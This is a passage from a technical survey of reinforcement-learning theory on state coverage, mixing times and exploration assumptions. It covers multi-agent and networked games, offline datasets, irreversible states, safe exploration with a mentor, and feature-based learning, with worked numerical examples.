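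The temperature also has to fall very slowly, because the updates divide by action probabilities that may become tiny. Under the formula Sayin and colleagues suggest, it falls roughly as $1/\ln c$ in the long run, where $c$ is the number of visits to a state. In their simulation of this case, the temperature starts at 0.07. After a million visits to a state it would be 0.066, and halving it would take more than $10^{98}$ visits. So in practice, the agents keep a positive temperature even in the version that converges exactly.

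The simulations used a game with five states and three actions per agent, with transition probabilities that satisfied one assumption or the other. In both cases, the value estimates approached the equilibrium values, as expected from the theorem. By the same theorem, a weighted average of each agent's past policies also approaches equilibrium, exactly or with an error proportional to $\tau_\infty$. Cai and colleagues point out that the agents' current policies may still cycle.

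### An opponent who does not follow the algorithm

These results mostly assume that all agents run the same method. An agent in a competitive setting cannot rely on this, since its opponent may use a different method or may not be learning at all.

Under the assumption that every joint policy mixes, the first agent still covers the states. If the door opens by itself on at least 10% of steps, the agents get inside within 10 steps on average, even if the second agent never pushes. The first agent only has to try all its own actions.

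Under the weaker, one-policy assumption, a single uncooperative opponent can prevent coverage. The door game satisfies this assumption, but an agent who never pushes keeps the other outside forever. Sayin and colleagues state that, under either of their assumptions, the agents visit every state infinitely often "independent of how players play". Under the one-policy assumption, this can be true only of agents who keep using the softmax.

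They also prove that their learner finds a best reply to an opponent whose policy converges, provided that policy gives every action positive probability. In the door game, this covers an opponent who pushes on one step in a thousand but not one who never pushes. Chen and colleagues likewise assume that both agents follow the algorithm when they prove bounds for games with several states.

The missing coverage does no harm while the door stays shut, but the opponent decides when to start pushing. If it later does, and the agent has to make a choice inside, the agent has only the initial guesses in its table to rely on.

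The assumption that every joint policy mixes guarantees visits to states, but the agent can't make the opponent try all of its actions there. An agent that has learned a best reply to an opponent who always waits may know nothing about what happens when that opponent pushes. The tables in D'Andrea and Light have an entry for every joint action, so learning them depends on all the agents exploring.

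In some games that fail the every-policy assumption, one agent can still get coverage by itself. In the two-agent version of the stay-or-switch world, the state changes only when exactly one agent switches. The assumption fails because both agents may always stay, but either agent can keep the state changing by tossing a coin to decide whether to switch. In the door game, the first agent has no policy that gets coverage by itself.

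A variant of the deletion procedure distinguishes the two kinds of game. For each target $t$, it deletes any state in which, for every action of the opponent, the learner has some action that may lead outside the remaining set. If the remaining set ends up empty for every $t$, a learner whose policy is soft with margin $\lambda$ reaches every state within $|\mathcal S|$ steps with probability at least $(\lambda p_{\min})^{|\mathcal S|}$. The opponent can't prevent this if it must choose its action before seeing the learner's.

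In the games that Kalathil and colleagues study, an adversary chooses its action after the first agent moves, and can use anything it has observed so far, including that move. In the two-agent stay-or-switch world, such an adversary could copy the first agent. Either both would switch or neither would, so the state would never change, however the first agent randomized. Kalathil and colleagues exclude this game by requiring every pair of policies to produce an irreducible chain.

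An agent can also aim for less than full knowledge of the game. Cai and colleagues give a second algorithm that explores by optimism, like UCRL2, and needs no condition on the transitions. If both agents use it, their choices in the states they visit get close to equilibrium on average, assuming equilibrium play from the next step onward. The average distance shrinks as $t^{-1/10}$. This average includes only visited states, so the result holds even if the agents never reach some parts of the game.

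The algorithm also inherits a guarantee from the earlier method it builds on. The agent's long-run performance against any opponent is at least as good as the equilibrium value of the game. In the zero-sum door game, the first agent's equilibrium value is 0, and it receives 0 even if it never finds out what is inside.

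## How coverage shrinks as agents are added

Suppose a door opens only if every agent pushes it at the same step, and each agent independently pushes on 5% of steps. Two agents open the door once every 400 steps on average, five agents once every 3.2 million steps, and ten agents once every $10^{13}$ steps or so. Each added agent multiplies the average wait by 20, even though every agent explores as much as before.

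Adding agents does not always make coverage harder. If one push is enough to open the door, ten agents open it on 40% of steps. The agents' probabilities multiply when reaching a state requires a particular joint action, and a proof that applies to every game has to allow for this case.

### A mixing bound for soft joint policies

Let the margin $\lambda_i$ of agent $i$ be the smallest probability it gives to any action, and let $\Lambda$ be the product of all the agents' margins. Every joint action has a probability of at least $\Lambda$, so at each step the agents behave as if they followed an exploring joint policy with probability $\Lambda$ and some other policy otherwise.

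Chen and colleagues use this to bound the mixing time of every soft joint policy in a two-agent game. Let $t_b(\eta)$ be the number of steps the exploring joint policy needs to come within $\eta$ of its stationary distribution, and let $\mu_{\min}$ be the smallest probability in that distribution. Let $r$ be a number of steps after which the exploring policy could be in any state, wherever it started. In the paper's March 2023 version, the bound for a soft joint policy $\pi$ is

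$$t_\pi(\eta)\leq\frac{t_b(\eta)}{\Lambda^{r}\,\mu_{\min}}.$$

If both margins are 0.05, $\Lambda$ is 0.0025. With $r=3$ and $\mu_{\min}=0.1$, the bound is $6.4\times10^8$ times the mixing time of the exploring policy. The same reasoning applies to any number of agents, and the table holds the other numbers fixed as agents are added.

| Agents | Product of margins | Factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|
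| 1 | 0.05 | 80,000 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | $6.4\times10^{8}$ |
| 5 | $3.1\times10^{-7}$ | $3.3\times10^{20}$ |
| 10 | $9.8\times10^{-14}$ | $1.1\times10^{40}$ |

These are upper bounds, and many games mix far faster. But the power of $\Lambda$ reflects a real difficulty in some games. In a combination lock that needs three correct joint actions in a row, two agents who each pick the right action 5% of the time take about 64 million steps to open it.

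The bound as written cannot hold at every accuracy. Suppose the second agent has only one action and the first is in the stay-or-switch world. A coin-tossing policy there reaches its stationary distribution exactly after one step, so $t_b(\eta)$ is 1 however small $\eta$ is. With a margin of 0.1 for the first agent, the formula gives 20 steps. An agent that stays with probability 0.9 needs 28 steps to come within 0.001. A safe replacement is roughly

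$$\frac{r\ln(1/\eta)}{\Lambda^r\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest probability of any move between two states in $r$ steps under the exploring policy. This follows from the earlier argument for geometric mixing, and it depends on the margins in the same way.

The margins in Chen and colleagues' algorithm come from a softmax, so they can be tiny, as they can in Sayin and colleagues' algorithm. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between $-1$ and $1$, two actions and a temperature of 1, the guaranteed margin is only about two in a billion. Chen and colleagues prove that the agents approach equilibrium to within $\xi$ after on the order of $1/\xi^2$ steps, apart from an error proportional to the temperature. Lowering the temperature reduces that error but also shrinks the margins, and the constant in front of $1/\xi^2$ depends on the margins.

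Coverage shrinks partly because the agents explore independently. An agent with two actions has a margin of 0.05 if it chooses at random on 10% of steps. Ten such agents all explore on the same step only once in $10^{10}$ steps on average. With a shared signal for when to explore, which agents learning without a coordinator lack, all ten would explore together on one step in ten, and every joint action would have a probability of at least $0.1\times2^{-10}$, or about one in 10,000.

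### Learning rates when exploration fades

D'Andrea and Light show how the number of agents affects the speed of learning in their actor-critic method. For a game with $N$ agents, they prove that the average gain an agent could have made by always taking one fixed action in some state shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-q}$ after $T$ steps, for any

$$q<\frac{1}{2N(d+1)+4}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of steps in the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. To try a given joint action in a given state, the agents may have to make $d$ particular moves to get there and then choose that action. All $N$ agents may have to explore at once in each of these $d+1$ steps, for a total of up to $N(d+1)$ exploratory choices.

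The next table gives the limit on $q$ and the factor by which $T$ must grow to halve the bound at that limit.

| Agents | Longest route | Limit on $q$ | Growth in $T$ to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/12 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/20 | 1.0 million |
| 10 | 1 | 1/44 | $1.8\times10^{13}$ |
| 10 | 3 | 1/84 | $1.9\times10^{25}$ |

The agents explore at a rate of $(t+1)^{-q}$ at step $t$. With ten agents and routes of three steps, they would still choose at random about 85% of the time after a million steps. The theorem only limits how slow learning can be, and D'Andrea and Light do not prove that any game needs this long.

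The exponent in the bound for their second algorithm does not depend on the number of agents. The algorithm divides play into episodes of random length, each starting in a state drawn from a fixed distribution. The agents hold their policies fixed during an episode, then adjust them using the payoffs they received. The average gain from a fixed action falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes. The algorithm works in every finite discounted game, with no condition on which states can reach which others.

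The actor-critic method keeps a table with an entry for every joint action in every state, and the agents have to keep revisiting all of these entries. In the episodic method, each agent estimates only the gains from its own actions, using the payoffs it receives during an episode. However, the episodic method requires restarting the game, which a single continuing run does not allow.

### Agents with separate chains

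Some games don't require joint coverage of the states. In *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (Qin and Etesami, 2023), each agent has its own state, and only its own actions affect how that state changes. The agents still affect one another through their rewards. For example, each household in an energy market decides how much stored energy to use, and the price of any extra energy it buys depends on how much all the households buy.

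Suppose ten agents each have two states and two actions. The game has $4^{10}$, or about a million, joint state-action pairs, but each agent has only four of its own. An agent's average reward in each of its four pairs depends on the other agents only through how often each of them is in each of its own pairs. The agent can therefore estimate these rewards without seeing the others' states or actions, and without waiting for every joint pair to occur.

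Qin and Etesami make the every-policy assumption separately for each agent. Whatever policy an agent follows, its own chain must be ergodic, and each step must shrink the distance between any two distributions over its states by at least a fixed proportion. In the slippery world, each step shrinks the distance by at least 20%.

Aperiodicity matters when there are several agents, although a single learner can usually do without it. Suppose two agents each live in their own copy of the stay-or-switch world and always switch. Each agent keeps visiting both of its states, but if they start in opposite states, they are never in right at the same time. Each spends half its time in right, so multiplying their shares would wrongly predict that they are both there a quarter of the time. When both chains are ergodic, and therefore aperiodic, the joint chain is also ergodic, and its long-run shares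 are the products of the individual agents' shares.

Qin and Etesami also assume that an agent in any state can choose an action that takes it to any other state in one step with some minimum probability. The ring of twenty states fails this condition. Their algorithm requires each agent to give every action some minimum probability, and an episode ends once every agent has visited all its own state-action pairs.

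Waiting for every agent to finish adds little time. If each agent has at least an even chance of finishing in any block of $m$ steps, the chance that any of $N$ agents is unfinished after $j$ blocks is at most $N2^{-j}$. Doubling the number of agents therefore adds only one block to the time needed for a given level of confidence. The bound on the number of episodes grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so going from two identical agents to ten multiplies it by about 25. This bound guarantees only that an average measure of the agents' gains from deviating becomes small, which is weaker than guaranteeing that their final policies form an equilibrium.

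The episodes still need a signal that tells all agents when to update. Etesami (2026) removes this signal in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* and lets every agent update at every step. After an initial period, the average extra reward an agent could have earned by following any one fixed policy falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. The constants depend on how long individual agents take to cover their own states, not on how long the group takes to cover the joint states.

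The door game does not have this structure, because both agents' actions determine whether the door opens. Separate chains remove the need for joint coverage only when agents cannot block each other's movements.

### Agents in a network

Some systems fall between a fully shared state and completely separate chains. They are networks in which each agent's next state depends on its own action and the states of its neighbours. In an epidemic, for example, a person's risk of infection depends on their precautions and on whether their contacts are infected.

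*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) requires coverage only within neighbourhoods. An agent's neighbourhood of radius $k$ contains all agents within $k$ links of it. Under any policy and from any starting state, every combination of states and actions within a neighbourhood must have at least a fixed positive probability of occurring after some fixed number of steps. The assumption still applies to every policy, but it does not require every combination across the whole network to occur.

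Local coverage is enough for an approximate method because distant agents have little influence on an agent's discounted reward. A change outside the neighbourhood takes at least $k+1$ steps to reach the agent, and discounting reduces the value of everything after that. With rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring the rest of the network changes an agent's Q-values by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{k+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

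With a discount factor of 0.9, the radius must be at least 43 to bring this below 0.1. On a circle of 100 agents, a neighbourhood of that radius contains 87 of them.

Fast mixing can make the neighbourhoods much smaller. If, under every policy, an agent's own state-action distribution is within $2^{-t}$ of its long-run distribution after $t$ steps, the effect of a distant change fades through mixing as well as discounting. The paper's bound then falls below 0.1 at a radius of 4. The assumption that every joint policy mixes therefore reduces how much of the network an agent has to learn about, in addition to guaranteeing visits.

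How much this helps depends on the network. The table gives the number of state-action combinations in the largest neighbourhood of radius 4, for 100 agents, each with two states and two actions.

| Network | Agents in the neighbourhood | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9 | 262,144 |
| Square grid, 10 by 10 | 41 | $4.8\times10^{24}$ |
| Every agent linked to every other | 100 | $1.6\times10^{60}$ |

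If all combinations are about equally likely, the learning time grows in proportion to their number. But some combinations may be much rarer than others, so the size of a neighbourhood does not by itself guarantee coverage within it. The method also finds only a joint policy that small changes would improve little, and this may be far from the best joint policy.

In *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022) replace the every-policy condition with one exploring joint policy for the whole network. From it they derive local coverage for all policies whose action probabilities are not too uneven. Their sample bound grows as $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is the smallest long-run probability of any combination in a neighbourhood. They also prove that the agents get close to the best joint policy when the objective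 includes a bonus for random behaviour.

With two actions per agent and a discount factor of 0.5, their theorem requires the weight on that bonus to be about 725 times the largest reward. Under the policies the theorem covers, the probabilities of an agent's two actions then differ by less than 0.5%. Such agents choose actions almost uniformly at random, so their coverage is nearly as good as that of random play, and the theorem has little bearing on agents who care mainly about reward. Zhang and colleagues report that the method also worked well in simulations outside the range their theory covers.

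### Covering deviations in a fixed dataset

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot try what the data leave out. The data must therefore cover whatever the agents need to compare, and how much that is depends on the number of agents.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, study this in games where a new situation $x$ arrives at each round, regardless of what the agents did before. There is no chain to mix, so the only question is which joint actions the data contain. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$, and let $\mu(x,a)$ be the probability that a record in the dataset contains situation $x$ and joint action $a$. The data cover a joint policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

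$$\frac{\rho(x)\,\pi(a|x)}{\mu(x,a)}\leq C\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } a.$$

A larger $C$ means the data may contain fewer examples of what the policy does. Covering every joint policy requires $C$ to be at least the number of joint actions, because one of those policies always chooses the joint action that is rarest in the data. With ten agents and five actions each, that number is $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million.

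Covering a single equilibrium takes far less data, but the agents can't tell from that data that it is an equilibrium. Suppose the records of the door game show both agents always waiting and earning nothing. Waiting may be an equilibrium if pushing alone earns a negative reward, but not if it earns a positive one. The records would look the same in both cases.

To check an equilibrium, the agents need to know what reward each of them would get by deviating while the others keep their policies. If the equilibrium is deterministic, they need data on 41 joint actions in each situation: the equilibrium action and four deviations for each of the ten agents. Chen and Zhang credit Cui and Du (2022) with proving that coverage of these unilateral deviations is necessary for learning a Nash equilibrium from fixed data. Cui and Du also showed that, with this coverage, the amount of data needed can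 grow with the sum of the number of actions each agent has instead of the product.

But nobody can check this condition without knowing the equilibrium in advance. Chen and Zhang instead require the data to cover unilateral deviations from a known reference policy, and penalize each agent for moving away from its part of that policy. Their method applies to games in which a single function approximately tracks every agent's gain from deviating. With $n$ records, the agents' remaining gains from deviating shrink in proportion to $1/n$ rather than the usual $1/\sqrt n$, apart from an error that depends on how good this approximation is.

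The penalty also limits how far an equilibrium of the penalized game can be from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is now a positive constant, an agent's best response gives no action more than $e^{\eta}$ times its reference probability. When one of ten agents deviates, the other nine may together choose a joint action up to $e^{9\eta}$ times as often as the reference policy would. This factor is about 2.5 when $\eta=0.1$ and about 8,100 when $\eta=1$. Therefore, data that cover deviations from the reference policy also cover deviations from the equilibrium well only if the penalty is strong enough for the number of agents.

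## Are these assumptions too strong in practice?

Researchers still often assume that every policy mixes. Colaço Carr and colleagues, for example, describe the unichain and aperiodic conditions as standard in work on long-run averages. Whether such assumptions are reasonable depends on their purpose. A proof needs bounds for every chain that could arise during learning, whereas an algorithm only needs enough informative data. It may collect that data even in environments where the proof doesn't apply, and satisfying the assumptions doesn't guarantee that it will do so in a feasible amount of time.

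### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

An absorbing state is one the agent can never leave, such as the end of a game or a robot's permanent breakdown. If an environment has an absorbing state and at least one other state, no policy produces an irreducible chain, so even the one-policy assumption fails.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, made this objection to the communicating condition, which they call ergodicity. They complain that authors present it as a harmless technicality, even though most physical systems would break before exploring much. A model helicopter, for example, can't recover from a crash on its own.

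Baumann and colleagues call the every-policy condition "quite restrictive" and argue that it is often enough for every state to be escapable, meaning that the agent can leave it and reach the states where the optimal policy settles. An environment can meet this weaker condition even if some policies get stuck in bad states, as long as the agent can get out by switching to a better policy. A robot that has broken down fails even the weaker condition, because no policy can get it out of the broken state.

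Without further assumptions, no learner can handle irreversible choices. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. As with the earlier pair of one-state worlds, the agent fails with probability at least one half in one of the two cases. In those worlds, though, it could try B and go back to A, whereas here trying the wrong action leaves it with low reward forever.

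### Resets and random restarts

The usual remedy is to start a new game when one ends, so that the final position leads to the opening position and is no longer absorbing. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* points out that such resets make learning easier. Methods that combine resets with bonuses for rarely tried actions can avoid the constants that measure how hard it is to reach each state.

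Resets alone don't guarantee coverage. The combination lock returns the agent to the start after every mistake, yet an agent that chooses actions by coin toss still needs two million steps to open it.

Resets also change which policy is best. The delivery robot from Baumann and colleagues earned about 89 points per ten-step trip on the direct route, with a 1% risk of destruction, and 80 points per twenty-step trip on the safe one. If someone immediately replaces a destroyed robot, with a penalty of $C$ points, the direct route averages $8.9-0.001C$ points per step and the safe route 4, so the direct route is better whenever the penalty is below 4,900 points. Without replacement, the direct route has a long-run average of zero. An agent trained with free resets will therefore learn to take risks that it should avoid when it can't be replaced.

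A restart can also be purely mathematical. Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, assume that every policy is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class. They justify this by noting that one can add a tiny constant to every transition probability and rescale, which they say changes each policy's average reward by an amount of order $\epsilon$. This is equivalent to moving the agent to a random state with some small probability $\epsilon$ at each step:

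$$p_\epsilon(s'|s,a)=(1-\epsilon)\,p(s'|s,a)+\frac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal S|}.$$

Every policy now spends at least $\epsilon/|\mathcal S|$ of its time in each state. The first random move erases the influence of the starting state, so the mixing time is at most about $1.4/\epsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy's discounted value changes by more than $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, values change by at most 0.009, and every chain mixes within about 13,900 steps. In discounted problems, the every-policy assumption can therefore be satisfied in theory with almost no change to the values, but the guaranteed mixing time is long and the guaranteed share of time in each state is small.

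Long-run averages are more sensitive. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it works and breaks with probability 0.001 per step, so its long-run average is zero. If a broken robot is repaired with probability 0.001 per step, the average rises to one half. Keeping it below 0.01 requires a repair probability of at most about one in 100,000. For some policies, no $\epsilon$ is small enough. In the stay-or-switch world, an agent that always stays averages 1 if it starts in right. With random restarts it averages one half, however rare the restarts are. The claim that the effect is of order $\epsilon$ therefore fails for policies with more than one recurrent class, which are the policies the change is meant to fix.

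The altered environment exists only in the proof, so a real robot that breaks will not collect the data the theorem guarantees unless someone repairs it.

### Coming home and asking for help

Moldovan and Abbeel keep the irreversible states and restrict how the agent explores. The agent starts with a belief about the environment, which is a probability distribution $\beta$ over possible MDPs. It also has a home state $s_0$, and someone may recall it at a random time $T$. An exploring policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

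$$\mathbb E_{P\sim\beta}\,\mathbb E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\Pr\nolimits^{P}_{\pi_r}\big(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T\big)\Big]\geq\delta.$$

In words, an agent that stops exploring at time $T$ gets home with probability at least $\delta$, averaged over the environments it considers possible.

A single return policy has to work in all those environments. Suppose the agent is sure it could get back from some state, but thinks the way back is equally likely to be up or left. Each case needs a different policy, and the agent doesn't know which one to use, so going to that state is unsafe. Banning dangerous states or actions isn't enough to prevent this kind of harm in general. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and a ruinous one start with the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do next.

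Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. It never breaks the safety limit, but it may leave safe places unexplored. In simulations, including exploration of Martian terrain, it explored more than standard methods, which tended to get stuck. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) gives similar guarantees with less computation. Its agent starts from a few state-action pairs known to be safe. Because the method assumes that risk varies smoothly, the agent can estimate whether a neighbouring state is safe before entering it.

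Both methods change the agent's goal from finding the best policy in the whole environment to finding what it can learn while still being able to return to where it started. The agent also needs prior knowledge that relates states it has visited to states it hasn't, because trying a fatal action would end its learning.

A mentor can supply the missing knowledge. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper on this approach, notes that some methods without outside help assume instead that the agent knows a safe policy from the start, observes the safety costs and gets periodic resets. Plaut and colleagues drop all three. Their agent can ask at any step what the mentor would do. It works as follows:

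1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent looks for an earlier state in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If there is one within a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and remembers the answer.

This works if the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in similar states. After $T$ steps in an $n$-dimensional state space, both the number of questions and the reward lost relative to the mentor are at most of order

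$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from a logarithm and constants. The bound on questions per step therefore falls to zero, but slowly. With one dimension, halving it takes 16 times as many steps. With ten dimensions, it takes about four million times as many.

The agent now aims to match the mentor's performance, which may be well below the best possible. Plaut and colleagues report a stronger result from Kosoy (2019) for finite environments, where the agent can approach optimal reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The mentor then serves as an exploring policy, and the agent gets its coverage from someone who already knows where the dangers are.

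### Assuming what the algorithm has to achieve

Some analyses assume good mixing and coverage only for the policies that the algorithm generates. Hamza and Chen call this circular. Checking the assumption requires controlling the sequence of policies, and the convergence of that sequence is what has to be proved.

A theorem of this kind is still valid, but a reader can't tell when it applies. In some environments, its assumption even contradicts its conclusion. In the stay-or-switch world, for example, the optimal policy never returns to left, so as a learner approaches this policy, the share of time its current policy spends in left falls to zero. Suppose a proof assumes that every policy during learning spends at least 5% of its time in each state. An agent that takes the best action with probability $1-x$ in both states spends a share $x$ of its time in left, so the assumption holds only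 if the agent never takes the best action more than 95% of the time, which rules out converging to the optimal policy.

The one-policy assumption avoids the circularity because it concerns only the environment, but it does not address the case of a robot that breaks.

Circular assumptions also affect an algorithm directly when its settings depend on unknown constants. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* notes that earlier methods need the mixing rate and the stationary distribution to choose step sizes or the number of samples. Practitioners tune these settings by trial and error, so the guarantee no longer covers the algorithm they run. The paper's stopping rule does not require the mixing rate or the stationary distribution.

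### Exploration that never stops

Learning aims for a policy that nearly always takes the best action, so the other actions rarely appear in the data that policy generates. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* notes that many analyses assume every action always has some minimum probability, even though the policy may converge to a deterministic one.

The same conflict arises in analyses of SARSA, which learns the value of its own behaviour. According to Nanda and Chen, two of them assume that the policy responds only weakly to changes in the table. A nearly greedy policy responds strongly, since a tiny change can reverse the order of two actions. But Singh and colleagues showed that SARSA reaches the optimal values only if its policy can come arbitrarily close to greedy, so the two analyses do not establish that SARSA reaches those values.

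The standard reply is to keep exploring at a fixed rate and accept a small loss of reward while doing so. A learner can also reduce the rate over time. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* reports that simply adding random actions to policy-gradient methods led to a bound of order $1/\xi^4$ on the number of samples, where $\xi$ is the target accuracy, and that a carefully timed schedule reduced the bound to $1/\xi^2$. For an accuracy of 0.01, this lowers the bound from 100 million samples to 10,000, ignoring constants.

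Exploration does far more harm when some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a robot has ten actions in every state, one of which destroys it. If it picks a random action on 10% of steps, it lasts 100 steps on average. If it does so on 0.1% of steps, it lasts 10,000. Giving every action a fixed minimum probability guarantees that the robot will try everything, so it will eventually destroy itself. A permanent minimum is reasonable only if the agent can recover from every action it applies to.

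### How slowly do real tasks mix?

An assumption can hold with constants so large that it is useless. The compactness argument for a common mixing bound doesn't show how large the bound is, but Arda and Eryilmaz also give a condition that does. There must be a number $\alpha>0$ and a distribution $\nu$ over states such that

$$p(s'|s,a)\geq\alpha\,\nu(s')\quad\text{for all } s,\,a \text{ and } s'.$$

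Under this condition, whatever the agent does, it jumps with probability $\alpha$ to a state drawn from $\nu$, as if it had restarted, so every chain mixes within about $1.4/\alpha$ steps. The slippery world meets the condition with $\alpha=0.2$. Nanda and Chen's ring does not meet it for any $\alpha$, because two distant states have no possible next state in common. The same is true of most tasks in which an agent has to travel.

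Riemer and colleagues measured something close to a mixing time in tasks built from seven Atari games. An agent with a trained policy for each game played one game for a fixed number of steps, then switched to another at random. They recorded how many steps the average reward since the start took to come within a given error of the long-run average and stay there. With 10,000 steps per turn, this took more than 70,000 steps (the time needed to play each game once) unless they accepted an error of more than 30%. The time grew in proportion to the number of games and the length of each turn, and turn length had a similar effect in simulated robot-control tasks.

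A common test of continual learning uses six games with 50 million steps per turn. Riemer and colleagues extrapolate from their results to estimate that the average reward on this test would take about 5 billion steps to come within 10% of its long-run value, and about 15 billion to come within 5%.

The longest turns measured lasted 30,000 steps, so these figures rest on an extrapolation by a factor of more than 1,600. The extrapolation is still plausible, because the experimenters' timetable determines how fast the environment mixes, whatever policy the agent follows. For the same reason, the figures provide little information about how fast a single Atari game mixes.

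The measure also differs from the usual mixing time, because early rewards still affect the average long after the chain's state has nearly stopped depending on where it began. The wandering policy, for example, has a mixing time of 2. When it starts from left, its expected total reward falls short of the long-run prediction by about 1.1. Averaging divides this shortfall by the number of steps, so the average takes 17 steps to come within 10% of its long-run value and 167 to come within 1%.

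Slow switching between tasks harms learning in practice. Riemer and colleagues trained a simple agent for 10,000 steps to reach goals in a three-dimensional grid, varying the number of goals and how long each lasted. With a single goal, the agent learned almost perfectly. With many long-lasting goals, it did little better than an agent that moved at random, because it kept adapting to the current goal and forgetting what it had learned about the others. A learner can reduce this problem by storing old experience and training on it again, which changes the data it learns from without making the environment mix any faster.

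More recent measurements suggest that tasks differ a good deal in how quickly dependence on the past fades. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, followed trained agents in three standard test environments and estimated how much a short stretch of recent history helps to predict later states and actions. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft, this dependence faded quickly and roughly exponentially. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the dependence faded much more slowly, and the exponential pattern that proofs usually assume was less evident.

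The agents in that study learn from small batches of stored experience. Halgryn and colleagues found that with their own sampling method, dependence within a batch faded roughly exponentially in all three environments, including CartPole. The dependence that matters for learning is in the training data, and it can be much weaker than the dependence in the run that produced the data.

Their theory still attaches a high price to the dependence that remains. Suppose the function to be learned has smoothness $s$ and effectively depends on $d$ variables. With $n$ samples, their bound on the error shrinks as

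$$n^{-\frac{s}{2s+2d}}\quad\text{instead of}\quad n^{-\frac{s}{2s+d}}$$

for independent samples. With $s=1$ and $d=4$, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data instead of 64 times. For Q-learning with a table and a fixed behaviour policy, by contrast, slow mixing only lengthened the start-up phase. Since the new result is an upper bound, the large cost may come from the method of proof.

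### Working without a known mixing time

The mixing time is hardest to estimate from data when it is long, which is also when the estimate matters most. If an agent changes state with probability one in a million per step, then after 1,000 steps 99.9% of runs are still in the state where they started. The data from those runs show one constant state and no evidence that another exists.

Some methods do reasonably well with only a rough estimate of the mixing time. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) uses such an estimate to compute guarantees on a policy's performance. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the estimate ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps, and larger values gave looser but still informative guarantees. Too small a value can make the guarantee false, so the paper recommends guessing high. In normal use, its method compares estimates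 from several signals and keeps the largest so far, though this can't detect a region that the agent has never entered.

Other methods avoid the estimate altogether. Many algorithms add up the rewards from several steps before they consult their value estimates, and they have to decide how many steps to use. One theoretical result, for agents that learn about the policy they follow, ties this number to the mixing time. Han, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, replace it with a random stopping rule. If the behaviour policy chose an action with probability $\pi_b(a|s)$ and the policy being learned would choose it with probability $\pi(a|s)$, the sum continues past that action with probability

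$$1-\min\left\{1,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}\right\}.$$

If the two policies are identical, the method uses a single step. If the old policy took the action half the time and the new one would take it 10% of the time, the sum continues with probability 0.8. Han and colleagues tested the method on five robot-control tasks without tuning it separately for each, and it had the best overall score among the multi-step variants they compared. Their convergence results require further conditions and mostly concern the evaluation of a fixed policy, so the experiments go well beyond what the theory covers.

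### When no state comes back

In a continuous state space, an agent cannot visit every state infinitely often, because it may never return to any state. An agent that learns from camera images, for example, may never see exactly the same image twice. The learner therefore has to apply what it learned in one state to others, and coverage has to be defined in some other way.

One option is to describe each state by a short list of features and assume that values are a weighted sum of them. Suppose states are points $x$ between 0 and 1, and the value of a state is $a+bx$. The agent only has to learn $a$ and $b$, and it can do so without seeing any point twice. But the data have to be spread out. If every observation has the same random error, an agent that has only seen points between 0 and 0.1 needs about 270 times as many observations as one whose data cover the whole interval to predict the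 value at $x=1$ equally well.

Proofs usually state this requirement in terms of the matrix

$$\Sigma=\mathbb E\big[\phi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)^{\top}\big],$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of features and the average is over the data. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ must be positive, which means that the data vary in every direction that could affect the values. If each state-action pair has a feature of its own, the smallest eigenvalue is the share of the rarest pair, so the condition reduces to the familiar one for tables. Features therefore help only if there are far fewer of them than there are pairs, and only as far as the weighted sum fits the true values. Hamza and Chen warn that several actor-critic papers make assumptions about features that cannot hold for tables, so their results don't carry over.

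*Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* also changes which states count. Its version with features weights states by their discounted share of visits,

$$\kappa^\pi_q(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\Pr\nolimits_\pi(S_t=s\mid S_0=q).$$

The discounted state distribution is the distribution of the agent's position when it stops, if it starts in $q$ and stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. It exists for every policy, even if the chain doesn't mix. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent takes only nine steps on average before it stops.

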